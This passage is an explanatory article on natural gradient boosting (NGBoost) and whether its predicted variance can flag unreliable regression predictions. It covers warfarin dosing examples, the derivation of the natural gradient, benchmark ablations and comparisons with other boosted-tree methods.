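# Predicted variance from probabilistic boosting as a warning of unreliable regression predictions

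## Point predictions, predictive distributions and the idea of a warning signal

Regression is the prediction of a number, such as a drug dose, a river level or tomorrow's temperature, from known inputs. Most regression models return a single number for each case, called a point prediction. A probabilistic regression model returns a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and the spread of that distribution can serve as a warning. Where the spread is wide, the prediction may be far off, and someone should perhaps check it before acting on it. Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, is commonly used for tabular data. *NGBoost* (Duan, Avati and colleagues, 2020) extended it so that each prediction comes with its own variance. Whether that variance is a good warning has to be tested, and the answer depends on the kind of unreliability.

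Large errors in dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, can be dangerous because too little leaves a patient exposed to clots and too much can cause major bleeding. The stable dose varies roughly tenfold between patients. Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, trained a range of models on 4,830 patients from an international research dataset and tested them on 1,207 others. For a 68-year-old man, their prototype dosing screen shows a predicted dose of 31.8 mg a week and a 90% interval of 13.0 to 50.6 mg, which should contain the true dose nine times in ten.

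Suppose NGBoost predicts the same 31.8 mg a week for two hypothetical patients, A and B. In the warfarin study, its 90% intervals had an average width of 26.7 mg a week for patients recorded as Japanese and 49.1 mg for patients recorded as African-American. If A's interval has the smaller width and B's the larger, A's true dose probably lies between about 18 and 45 mg, and B's between about 7 and 56 mg. Both intervals are wide, but a doctor who saw only the 31.8 mg prediction for each patient would have no reason to monitor B more closely than A.

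### How boosted trees arrive at a number

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs: is the patient over 65, does she carry a certain variant of the gene *VKORC1*? Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and every case in the same leaf gets the same value. One small tree gives a crude prediction. Gradient boosting builds many of them in sequence, each fitted to what the earlier ones left unexplained. With squared error as the measure of loss, the procedure is:

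1. Predict the training average for everyone.
2. Subtract the current prediction from each actual outcome. The differences are the residuals.
3. Fit a shallow tree to the residuals, so that each leaf holds the average residual of the training cases in it.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate, add it to the current prediction, and return to step 2.

Say the average dose is 32 mg and one patient needs 45, so her residual is 13. If the patients in her leaf have an average residual of 8 and the learning rate is 0.1, her prediction rises from 32 to 32.8. Hundreds of such steps follow. In the notation of Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, step $t$ is

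$$F^{(t)}(x) = F^{(t-1)}(x) + \epsilon\, h^{(t)}(x),$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs, $F$ for the running prediction, $h$ for the new tree and $\epsilon$ for the learning rate. The word "gradient" comes in because the residual is the downhill direction of (half) the squared error: it gives the way, and how far, to move the prediction in order to reduce the loss. For some other loss, the trees fit that loss's downhill direction instead. This freedom is what makes it possible to boost a variance as well as a mean.

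*LoBoost* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for boosted trees, ranks these models among the strongest off-the-shelf predictors for tabular regression. However, *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates for boosting as "far from straightforward" and the literature on them as sparse.

### From a number to a distribution

The predictive distribution is the probability distribution over possible outcomes that a model outputs for one case. Its variance is the predicted variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the outcome. If the distributions for the two warfarin patients are Normal (bell-shaped), the interval widths above correspond to standard deviations of about 8 mg for A and 15 mg for B.

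Training such a model takes a loss that rewards a good distribution, and squared error on the mean takes no account of the spread. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which compares a forecast distribution with the one outcome that occurred, and which the true distribution optimises on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain the appeal in terms of honesty: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she actually believes in, so there is nothing to gain from feigned confidence or from hedging. (Some authors orient the scores so that higher is better. Here lower is better throughout.)

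Two proper scoring rules recur in work on boosting. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of the density $p$ that the forecast gave to the outcome $y$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(y).$$

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the cumulative distribution $F$, the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$. It compares $F$ with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, and adds up the squared gap:

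$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

For A and B the scores come out as follows, depending on how far the true dose lies from 31.8 mg.

| Error in the prediction | NLL, A (spread 8) | NLL, B (spread 15) | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg/week | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 25 mg/week | 7.9 | 5.0 | 20.5 | 17.1 |

Under either rule, the narrow distribution scores better when the error is small and worse when it is large. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast whenever its density at the outcome is too low, even if most of its probability lay close by. The CRPS takes distance into account, and for a point prediction it reduces to the absolute error. With a Normal forecast, the NLL of a bad miss grows with the square of the error and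 the CRPS only about in proportion to it, so a few outliers can dominate an average NLL.

### Why squared error gives everyone the same variance

For a Normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ the NLL is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is fixed at one value for all cases, the left-hand term is a constant and the other is the squared error divided by a constant, so minimising the squared error also minimises the NLL. Duan and colleagues observe that ordinary boosting can therefore be read as a probabilistic model whose output is the mean of a Normal distribution with an unknown, constant variance. Averaging the squared residuals afterwards gives an estimate of that variance.

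The result is a valid predictive distribution, but it is useless as a warning. A flag marks a prediction that should not be used without further checks, and the simplest rule raises one when the predicted variance exceeds a threshold. If every patient has the same predicted variance, that rule flags all of them or none. Minimizing squared error can still estimate the mean well when the noise differs from case to case, but it doesn't show where the noise is large.

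Split conformal prediction, a popular remedy, has the same limit. In its basic form, it takes a finished model's errors on held-out cases and puts one margin around every new prediction, large enough to cover the desired share of those errors. *LoBoost* notes that a single margin can be much too wide where the noise is low. In the warfarin study, the average width of such intervals stayed between 37.6 and 38.1 mg a week in every ancestry group.

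### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

A prediction can be wrong because of data (aleatoric) uncertainty or knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty. Data uncertainty is the spread in the outcome that remains even if the true relationship between inputs and outcome is known. *LoBoost* lists its usual sources as unobserved inputs, measurement noise and intrinsic randomness. Knowledge uncertainty comes from limited training data or an unsuitable model. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two.

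The warfarin data lack some relevant inputs. The dataset's genetic panel omits several gene variants that lower the required dose and occur almost exclusively in people of African ancestry. Two patients can therefore look identical to any model trained on the data and still need different doses. Better genotyping would remove that spread, but adding more patients with the same measurements would not. Data uncertainty thus depends on which inputs are available, so "irreducible" is a slightly misleading word for it. The opposite problem arises when a patient is unlike anyone in the training set. Her dose may be perfectly predictable with the right data, but the model has had no similar patients to learn from.

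According to Malinin and colleagues, a single boosted model that outputs a mean and a variance captures only data uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate knowledge uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, but disagreement alone can understate the total uncertainty. Barmandah and colleagues trained five neural networks that differed only in their random seed and used the spread of the five predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Their 90% intervals contained only 24.9% of the true doses. They attribute this to the similarity of the networks, which is surely part of the cause. But the spread of five point predictions also doesn't account for noise in the outcome, so more varied networks would still have left out data uncertainty.

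### Three questions for a warning signal

Someone who wants to use predicted variance as a warning needs to know three things about it.

- **Does larger variance go with larger error?** This is error ranking: how well the variance orders cases from small to large actual error, whatever its scale.
- **Does the variance have the right size?** This is calibration. If the model gives a group of cases a variance of 64, their squared errors should average about 64.
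- **Does the variance rise on unfamiliar inputs?** An out-of-domain input is a case from a region that the training data do not cover, and a warning should ideally go off there even before anybody knows the outcome.

The warfarin study gives a rough, group-level view of error ranking. The table compares the interval widths with the average error that a different model made on each group when trained without that group (all figures in mg a week).

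| Recorded ancestry | Test patients | Width, single margin | Width, NGBoost | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 24 | 38.1 | 49.1 | 13.6 |
| Black | 73 | 37.8 | 47.2 | 12.0 |
| Black or African American | 52 | 37.7 | 46.7 | 13.4 |
| White | 493 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 9.4 |
| Caucasian | 124 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 10.9 |
| Chinese | 28 | 38.0 | 34.3 | 7.5 |
| Korean | 53 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 5.8 |
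| Japanese | 170 | 37.6 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

NGBoost's widths broadly follow the errors, which the single margin cannot do. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the errors are not from NGBoost's own predictions, some of the groups are small, and a signal that separates groups well can still do little to distinguish patients within a group.

People often check calibration through interval coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. In *Development and validation of predictive models for the hemodialysis adequacy index (Kt/V)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), NGBoost's 80% intervals for the effectiveness of a dialysis session covered 82.3% of outcomes in the internal validation set and 88.3% at other hospitals.

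### Why passing one test does not imply passing another

Good calibration is compatible with no error ranking at all. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, make the point with an imaginary weather service. Each day nature draws a state $\mu$ from a Normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from a Normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day's state and issues mean 0 and variance 2 every time. Over 10,000 simulated days, a standard check of where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions comes out essentially flat for both, as it should for a calibrated forecast. The climatological variance even has the right average size. It is also the same every day, so it cannot single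 out any of them. (Neither can the ideal forecaster's, as it happens: the noise in this world never changes, and there is nothing for a variance to flag.)

The warfarin results are a practical example of this. Overall coverage of the 90% intervals was similar, at 89.8% with the single margin and 89.0% with NGBoost, but among patients recorded as Black or African American it was 69.2% with the single margin and 86.5% with NGBoost. The single margin was too wide for some groups and too narrow for others, which averaged out to the right size.

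A model that ranks errors well without being calibrated is even easier to construct. Dividing every predicted variance by 100 leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a rule that sends the most uncertain tenth of patients for review still picks the same people. But the intervals become ten times too narrow, and a doctor who reads them as ranges of plausible doses will be badly misled. Whether poor ranking or poor calibration matters more depends on whether the user acts on the order of the cases or on the predicted variances themselves.

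A good average score does not show that predicted variance can warn of unreliable predictions either. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how an expected proper score combines three parts: miscalibration, minus discrimination (how much the forecasts tell cases apart), plus the general difficulty of the problem. Duan and colleagues compared NGBoost with a version restricted to a single constant variance, which cannot flag any prediction as less reliable than another. The full method had a far better NLL on the Yacht benchmark dataset (0.20 against 2.02), but the constant-variance version did slightly better on the Power dataset (2.66 against 2.79).

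Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest of the three for a single boosted model because of how its trees split the data. If the last split on age is at 80, two otherwise identical patients aged 81 and 104 land in the same leaf and get the same predicted mean and variance. Malinin and colleagues describe this effect more generally, noting that inputs outside the range of the training data get the prediction of the closest training cases. If the predicted variance is low at the edge of the data, it therefore stays low however far beyond that edge an input lies.

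Their experiments show that the same variance can perform very differently at ranking errors and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They scored the variance of single boosted models on both tasks, using rows from an unrelated dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. For error ranking, 0 is random and 100 is perfect; for detection, 50 is chance. On Yacht, the variance ranked errors very well (88 to 89) but barely detected the unfamiliar rows (57). On Protein, it ranked errors moderately well (48 to 49) and detected unfamiliar rows well (82 to 84). On Kin8nm, it scored a respectable 59 for error ranking but only 43 for detection, which is below chance because the model tended to give lower variance to the unfamiliar rows than to Kin8nm rows.

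## How natural gradient boosting predicts a mean and a variance

A boosted model can give each case its own variance only if it fits trees to the variance as well as to the mean. NGBoost, short for natural gradient boosting, does both in a single run. Duan and colleagues built it as a general recipe, and the user chooses three parts of it in advance:

- a base learner, the simple model added at each step, usually a shallow decision tree;
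- a family of probability distributions, such as the Normal, whose parameters the model will predict;
- a proper scoring rule to minimize, usually the NLL.

For a Normal distribution, the model predicts the mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of the standard deviation, $\log\sigma$. Using the logarithm keeps $\sigma$ positive, whereas boosting $\sigma$ directly could subtract enough to push it below zero. Steps in $\log\sigma$ also change $\sigma$ proportionally, so adding 0.1 raises $\sigma$ by about 10.5% whatever its current value.

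### The algorithm step by step

1. Ignore the inputs and find the one distribution that scores best on all the training outcomes together. With a Normal and the NLL, this has the mean and standard deviation of the training outcomes. Every case starts from it.
2. For each training case, calculate how the score changes with each parameter, and rescale the result into a natural gradient (derived below). This gives two numbers per case for a Normal.
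3. Fit one tree to each parameter's numbers, so one tree for $\mu$ and another for $\log\sigma$.
4. Find a factor $\rho$ by which to multiply both trees' outputs so that the total score on the training data improves. This is the line search.
5. Multiply again by a small learning rate $\eta$, subtract the result from each case's current parameters, and return to step 2.

After $M$ rounds, the parameters $\theta$ for a case with inputs $x$ are

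$$\theta(x) = \theta^{(0)} - \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} \rho^{(m)} f^{(m)}(x),$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the common starting point and $f^{(m)}$ stands for the trees of round $m$. A new case runs through all the trees and comes out with its own mean and its own standard deviation.

Because the mean and the spread have separate trees, they can depend on different inputs. Suppose the current $\sigma$ is 8 mg, and in some group of patients half need 12 mg more than predicted and half need 12 mg less. The average residual is zero, so the group's predicted mean doesn't need to change. But every error is larger than $\sigma$, so a tree for $\log\sigma$ that isolates the group will raise its predicted spread.

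The line search is fairly crude. Duan and colleagues start at $\rho = 1$ and halve it until the loss is lower than in the previous round. The software evidently also tries larger values of $\rho$, since the training logs in Stanford ML Group's *Usage*, a page of the official user guide, show a range of 0.5 to 8. Each round has a single $\rho$, shared by all cases and both parameters, and this matters for the rest of the argument.

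NGBoost can overfit if it runs for too many rounds. By default, it runs 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01. In an example on the Boston housing data in Stanford ML Group's *Tuning*, the training loss kept falling, from 3.66 at the start to 1.81 at round 400. The loss on held-out cases was lowest at round 244 and had risen to 3.13 by round 400, about the same as at round 100. Early stopping avoids this by ending the run once the held-out loss keeps rising. Without it, the predicted variance is likely to be too small, because it depends on the size of the training residuals, which shrink as the model overfits.

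### Deriving the natural gradient for a Normal

Write $s$ for $\log\sigma$. The NLL of one case is then

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + s + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2e^{2s}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\mu$ and $s$ gives the ordinary gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial s} = 1-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

This gradient treats steps of the same length in $\mu$ or $s$ as equally large, whatever the current values of $\mu$ and $s$. But shifting the mean by 1 mg changes a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mg far more than one with a standard deviation of 15 mg. The natural gradient measures a step by how much the distribution changes. Every proper scoring rule provides a measure of that change, which is how much worse a forecaster's expected score is when they issue one distribution and another is true.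 For the NLL, this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When the mean of a Normal shifts by 1 mg, the divergence is 0.5 at a standard deviation of 1 mg and about 0.002 at 15 mg.

For small steps, a matrix called the Fisher information captures the KL divergence. It is the average of the gradient multiplied by itself, taken over outcomes drawn from the current predicted distribution. With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, the ordinary gradient is $(-z/\sigma,\ 1-z^2)$. Under the predicted distribution $z$ is a standard Normal variable, so $z^2$ averages 1, $z^4$ averages 3 and odd powers average 0. The three distinct entries of the matrix are therefore:

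- for $\mu$ with itself, the average of $z^2/\sigma^2$, which is $1/\sigma^2$;
- for $s$ with itself, the average of $(1-z^2)^2 = 1-2z^2+z^4$, which is $1-2+3 = 2$;
- for $\mu$ with $s$, the average of $-z(1-z^2)/\sigma$, which is 0.

The Fisher information is thus $\text{diag}(1/\sigma^2,\,2)$, and the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by its inverse:

$$\left(\mu-y,\quad \frac12-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

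The left-hand component is the residual with its sign reversed. The algorithm subtracts gradients, so the mean moves towards the outcome, as in ordinary boosting with squared error. The other component is positive when the error is smaller than one standard deviation, which shrinks $\sigma$, and negative when the error is larger, which widens it. In any leaf of the $\log\sigma$ tree, the positive and negative values cancel when the squared errors average $\sigma^2$.

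An advantage of the natural gradient is that it changes the distribution in the same way however the user writes the parameters, for example with $\sigma$, $\sigma^2$ or $\log\sigma$. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. The extra computation is modest. NGBoost needs one series of trees per parameter and inverts one small matrix per case, which for a Normal only requires division.

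### One update in numbers

For example, a case might have a current prediction of $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 2$, with a learning rate of 0.1, a line-search factor of 1, and trees that fit this case exactly.

If the outcome is $y = 16$, the error is three standard deviations and the natural gradient is $(10-16,\ \tfrac12-\tfrac{36}{8}) = (-6,\,-4)$. Subtracting a tenth of it moves the mean to 10.6 and raises $\log\sigma$ by 0.4, so $\sigma$ becomes $2e^{0.4}$, or about 2.98. If the outcome is $y = 10$, the natural gradient is $(0,\,\tfrac12)$. The same step leaves the mean at 10 and lowers $\sigma$ to $2e^{-0.05}$, or about 1.90.

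An outcome exactly at the predicted mean lowers $\sigma$ by 5%, the most any outcome can lower it in one step. The three-sigma miss raises $\sigma$ by 49%, and a worse miss would raise it further. This asymmetry makes sense if the predicted distribution is right, because large misses are then rare and small ones common.

In practice, a tree rarely isolates one case. If both of these cases shared a leaf in both trees, the leaf values would be the averages, $-3$ and $-1.75$. Both cases would then have a predicted mean of 10.3 and a $\sigma$ of about 2.38. A case's predicted variance therefore always depends on the errors of the training cases that the trees group with it.

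### Why the ordinary gradient favours cases near the mean

The ordinary gradient for the variance is zero at the same point as the natural gradient, but the relative sizes of the steps for the mean and the variance are very different. The ordinary gradient's step for the mean is the residual divided by $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma$ starts as the spread of all outcomes, which may be large.

Suppose the starting distribution has a standard deviation of 10. One case lies at the starting mean, and another lies 10 units away. The table shows how 20 rounds of boosting change the prediction for each, with a learning rate of 0.1, a line-search factor of 1 and trees that fit both cases exactly.

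| After 20 rounds | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ of the case at the mean (started at 10) | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Remaining error of the other case (started at 10) | 9.8 | 1.2 |

With the ordinary gradient, the case at the mean gets a very confident prediction while the prediction for the distant case has barely moved. A larger line-search factor would not help, because it would move the distant case's prediction faster but also shrink $\sigma$ faster for the case at the mean. The imbalance also depends on the units. Recording a dose in grams instead of milligrams makes the mean's step a million times larger relative to the distance it has to cover.

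Duan and colleagues show the same thing on a toy dataset. Under the ordinary gradient, "lucky" examples that start close to the initial mean dominate the learning, and the model overfits them while underfitting the examples at the ends. The predicted spread would then be a poor warning signal, because it would partly reflect things that have little to do with noise. A narrow spread would partly mean that a case's outcome was typical of the training set, and a wide one that the predicted mean was still too far from the outcome.

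The Fisher information averages over the outcomes that the model expects, which avoids a problem with Newton's method. Newton's method rescales with second derivatives at the outcome that occurred, and a plain Newton step can go the wrong way. For a Normal with parameters $\mu$ and $\log\sigma$, the matrix of second derivatives for a single case has determinant $-2z^2/\sigma^2$, which is negative whenever the prediction is not exactly right. The loss therefore curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

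### The original benchmark

In 2020 Duan and colleagues tested NGBoost on ten datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection long used for such comparisons. They held out a random 10% of each dataset for testing, used a fifth of the rest to choose the number of rounds, and then refitted the model on the full 90%. They did this 20 times for eight of the datasets, five times for Protein and once for Year MSD, which has over half a million cases. NGBoost used a Normal distribution, trees up to three levels deep and the NLL.

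The comparison included deep ensembles (several neural networks whose predictions are combined), Gaussian processes, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a neural network, a classical statistical model with smooth curves for mean and spread, and forests that estimate a distribution in each leaf. On all five datasets with fewer than 1,600 cases, NGBoost had the best average NLL or was within the standard errors of the best. It did less well on several larger datasets, such as Kin8nm, where it scored −0.49 against −1.20 for deep ensembles. The neural network results came from earlier papers, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

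The ablation, in which Duan and colleagues changed one component at a time, is more useful for understanding the method. The table below shows its results alongside the accuracy of the point predictions. RMSE is the root mean squared error, and lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Cases | NLL, NGBoost | NLL, ordinary gradient | NLL, constant variance | RMSE, NGBoost | RMSE, standard boosting |
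|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.20 | 3.29 | 2.02 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Boston | 506 | 2.43 | 3.17 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 2.46 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.60 | 3.24 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.04 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 5.06 | 4.46 |
| Wine | 1,588 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Power | 9,568 | 2.79 | 3.79 | 2.66 | 3.79 | 3.01 |
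| Naval | 11,934 | −5.34 | −3.46 | −4.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 2.86 | 4.33 | 3.95 |
| Year MSD | 515,345 | 3.43 | 3.60 | 3.63 | 8.94 | 8.73 |

The natural gradient beat the ordinary one on nine of the ten datasets, often by a wide margin. On seven of them, boosting both a mean and a variance with the ordinary gradient was worse than holding the variance fixed. A version of Newton's method adapted to the curvature problem did even worse on every dataset.

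In *Multivariate Probabilistic Regression with Natural Gradient Boosting*, O'Malley, Lumpkin and colleagues (2021) confirmed this on simulated data, where they knew the true distribution. Their model predicts two correlated outcomes at once. With 10,000 training cases, the KL divergence between the predicted and true distributions averaged 0.043 with the natural gradient, 74.8 with the ordinary gradient and 20.6 with a constant variance. With the ordinary gradient, the model fitted the mean very poorly and predicted a large spread to compensate.

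They found the same pattern in ocean currents measured by drifting buoys. Boosting with the ordinary gradient had an RMSE of 24.1 cm/s, against 14.5 with the natural gradient, and its 90% prediction regions were more than three times as large. These regions covered 94% of outcomes and the natural gradient's covered 87%, so coverage alone would hardly have distinguished the two methods. Part of the gap may be because the ordinary gradient needed more training, since it was the only method to reach the cap of 1,000 rounds before early stopping ended the run.

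### What the benchmark leaves open about warnings

The gain over a constant variance is harder to interpret. On Boston, Energy and Concrete, it is within the standard errors. On Yacht, it looks very large, but Duan and colleagues set the constant variance from the residuals on the training data. Boosting can make these residuals much smaller than the errors on new cases, so the constant variance may be too small, which would greatly increase its NLL.

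A rough calculation shows how much this may matter. A Normal forecast whose single variance equals the mean squared error on the test cases has an average NLL of $\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \log(\text{RMSE}) + \tfrac12$. With NGBoost's own RMSE of 0.50 on Yacht, that comes to about 0.73. NGBoost's 0.20 is still clearly better, but the margin is about 0.5 instead of 1.8. For Year MSD the same formula gives 3.61 against NGBoost's 3.43. For Concrete it gives 3.04, exactly NGBoost's score, and for Power 2.75, slightly better than NGBoost's 2.79. (The constant has the benefit of hindsight here, and the published figures are rounded averages over splits, so small differences mean little.)

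On some of these datasets, letting the variance change from case to case improved NLL little or not at all. The variances may have carried no information about which predictions were bad, or they may have ranked the cases well but been too small overall, and an average NLL doesn't show which. On their project page, Duan and colleagues give manual fallback and human inspection as reasons to want an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, but the benchmark did not test NGBoost's variances for either use.

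NGBoost's point predictions were also less accurate than those of standard gradient boosting, which had the lower RMSE on nine datasets and tied on Naval to two decimal places. NGBoost's RMSE was 26% higher on Power (3.79 against 3.01) but only about 2% higher on Year MSD. Duan and colleagues note that they tuned NGBoost less aggressively and for the NLL instead of the RMSE, and they recommend a dedicated model when only the point prediction matters. A user could also take the prediction from a more accurate model and use NGBoost only for the warning. However, NGBoost's variance describes its own errors, so it would need testing against the errors of the other model.

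### How NGBoost compares in 2026

The benchmark results are now mostly of historical interest. *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression* (Koemen, 2026) compares nine tuned methods on 11 datasets, most of them from the same UCI collection. NGBoost had the worst average rank by CRPS, 6.91, compared with 1.91 for the best method. It also had the largest coverage error, with its 90% intervals missing their target by 11 percentage points on average. Even CatBoost's built-in mode for predicting a mean and a variance did better on both measures.

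Koemen was testing his own method and gave it 40 tuning trials per dataset, compared with 25 for NGBoost. This probably explains some of the difference, but not why NGBoost came last. NGBoost took about 8 seconds to fit and draw predictions, while the most accurate method took 323.

The strongest competitors to natural gradient boosting are no longer other boosting methods. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared models on 101 regression datasets. In September 2026, the leaders were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables that can predict outcomes in a new table without further training. The best of them had significantly better CRPS than the boosted-tree baselines, including one that outputs a Normal distribution for each case. The benchmark limits training to 2,400 cases at a time, so its results are weaker evidence about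 large datasets.

These rankings are a good reason not to assume that NGBoost gives the best available distribution, but because they are averages, they don't show whether a high predicted variance warns of an unreliable prediction.

### Choosing the distribution and the score

The Normal distribution is the default, and it often fits the outcome poorly. Patient B's warfarin forecast, with a mean of 31.8 mg and a standard deviation of 15 mg, gives a negative dose a probability of nearly 2%. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) had a similar problem when it used NGBoost for an outcome that can only lie between 0 and 89 days, and had to clip the predictions to that range.

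The log-normal distribution is a common choice for positive outcomes with a long upper tail. It is equivalent to modelling $\log y$ as Normal, and the source code of xgboost-distribution, a package built on the boosting library XGBoost, implements it by replacing $y$ with $\log y$ and reusing the Normal formulas. Two predictions with medians of 10 and 40 and the same log-scale standard deviation of 0.3 have standard deviations of about 3.2 and 12.8 in the original units. A threshold on the variance in the original units would therefore tend to flag large predictions, while a threshold on the log-scale standard deviation would flag predictions that may be off by a large percentage. Which is better depends on whether absolute or relative errors matter more.

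The exponential distribution, also available in NGBoost, has one parameter, and its standard deviation always equals its mean. Flagging the cases with the highest variance therefore flags those with the highest predictions, so the variance provides no additional warning.

The Laplace distribution is worth considering when the data contain outliers, because it has heavier tails than the Normal, along with a sharper peak. Stanford ML Group's *Developing NGBoost* uses it to show how to add a distribution. Its parameters are a location $\mu$ and the logarithm of a scale $b$, and the ordinary gradient of the NLL with respect to $\log b$ is $1-|y-\mu|/b$. This gradient uses the absolute error instead of the squared error. The Fisher information for $\log b$ is 1, so the natural gradient is the same. If the outcome in the worked example above had been 30 instead of 16, it would have been ten standard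 deviations from the prediction. One step with a perfectly fitting tree would then multiply the Normal's $\sigma$ by about 140, but the scale of a Laplace distribution with the same initial standard deviation by only about 3.7. In practice, leaf averages and the line search reduce such jumps, though a few extreme outcomes can still inflate the predicted variance of every example that shares their leaves.

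Changing the scoring rule is another way to limit the influence of outliers. In electricity markets, for example, *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) trained NGBoost with the CRPS instead of the NLL. The natural gradient then measures distance by the change in the cumulative distribution. For a Normal, the natural gradient for $\log\sigma$ works out to $4\sqrt{\pi}\,\varphi(z)-2$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Normal density. This never falls below −2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 and a line-search factor of 1, no outlier can raise $\sigma$ by more than 22% in one step.

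Survival data require a further adjustment because some survival times are right-censored. If a study ends while a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that her survival time exceeds some time $t$. Her NLL is then minus the logarithm of the predicted probability that she survives beyond $t$. If that probability is already close to 1, her case has almost no effect on the fit. *Usage* lists the log-normal and the exponential as the distributions that support censoring, and it notes the assumption that censoring is independent of survival among patients with the same inputs. If the sickest patients tend to drop out early, this assumption fails, and both the predicted mean and variance can be wrong.

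### The software

Duan and colleagues distribute NGBoost as a free Python package built on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. After fitting, one command returns point predictions and another returns the full distribution for each case, which gives the standard deviation. A user who adds a new distribution doesn't have to derive its Fisher information for the log score, because the package can estimate it by drawing random samples, though this is slower than using a formula. The package has no such fallback for the CRPS.

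The package is still under active development, with six releases between January and October 2025 and more since. The notes for version 0.5.11, as NewReleases reproduces them, include early stopping for survival models and the option of a different base learner for each parameter. This option could be useful for warnings because squared errors are noisier than the errors themselves, so $\log\sigma$ may benefit from a simpler tree than $\mu$, although this needs testing on the data at hand. An earlier release, listed in Stanford ML Group's *Releases*, added a way to update a fitted model as new data arrive, which would suit industrial monitoring. But the developers warn that they have not fully tested this feature and that users should do so before relying on it in production.

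The original package's main weakness is that it is slow, and several faster packages implement the same idea. One of them, ngboost-lightning, keeps the algorithm but builds its trees with the LightGBM library. According to its documentation, it trains 5 to 13 times faster on datasets of more than 10,000 cases. It offers 12 distributions, including the Student t, another heavy-tailed alternative to the Normal.

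## Other ways to get a predictive distribution from boosted trees

Like NGBoost and its faster versions, some other boosted-tree methods fit the spread during training. Others train an ordinary model for the mean and then calculate a spread from its trees. This matters for warnings because the resulting spreads measure different things, even when the predicted means are nearly the same.

### CatBoost and XGBoostLSS

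CatBoost, a popular gradient boosting library, has a built-in objective that minimizes the NLL of a Normal distribution. Trained on the usual inputs and outcomes, it returns a mean and a variance for each case, as NGBoost does. XGBoostLSS does the same with XGBoost and offers many other distributions. LSS stands for location, scale and shape, meaning the centre of the distribution, its width, and features such as the heaviness of its tails. XGBoostLSS fits separate trees for each of these parameters.

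XGBoost's steps differ from NGBoost's in a way that affects the variance. Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, give the usual formula for the value of a leaf in modern boosting libraries:

$$-\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i + \lambda},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for training case $i$, $h_i$ is its second derivative, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the steps small. For the $\log\sigma$ of a Normal, $g = 1-z^2$ and $h = 2z^2$, where $z$ is the error divided by $\sigma$. If $r$ is the average of $z^2$ in the leaf and $\lambda$ is negligible, the step is $(r-1)/(2r)$. The natural gradient gives $(r-1)/2$.

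| Average squared error in the leaf | Natural gradient step in $\log\sigma$ | XGBoost step in $\log\sigma$ | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4\sigma^2$ | +1.5 | +0.375 | +0.69 |
| $\sigma^2/4$ | −0.375 | −1.5 | −0.69 |

Both steps are zero when the squared errors average $\sigma^2$, so both methods have the same target variance. But the natural gradient widens a distribution that is too narrow faster than XGBoost's step does, and narrows one that is too wide more slowly. Early stopping usually ends training before the variance has converged in every leaf, so two packages that fit the same Normal to the same data may well predict different variances for the same case.

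### PGBM: leaf values as random variables

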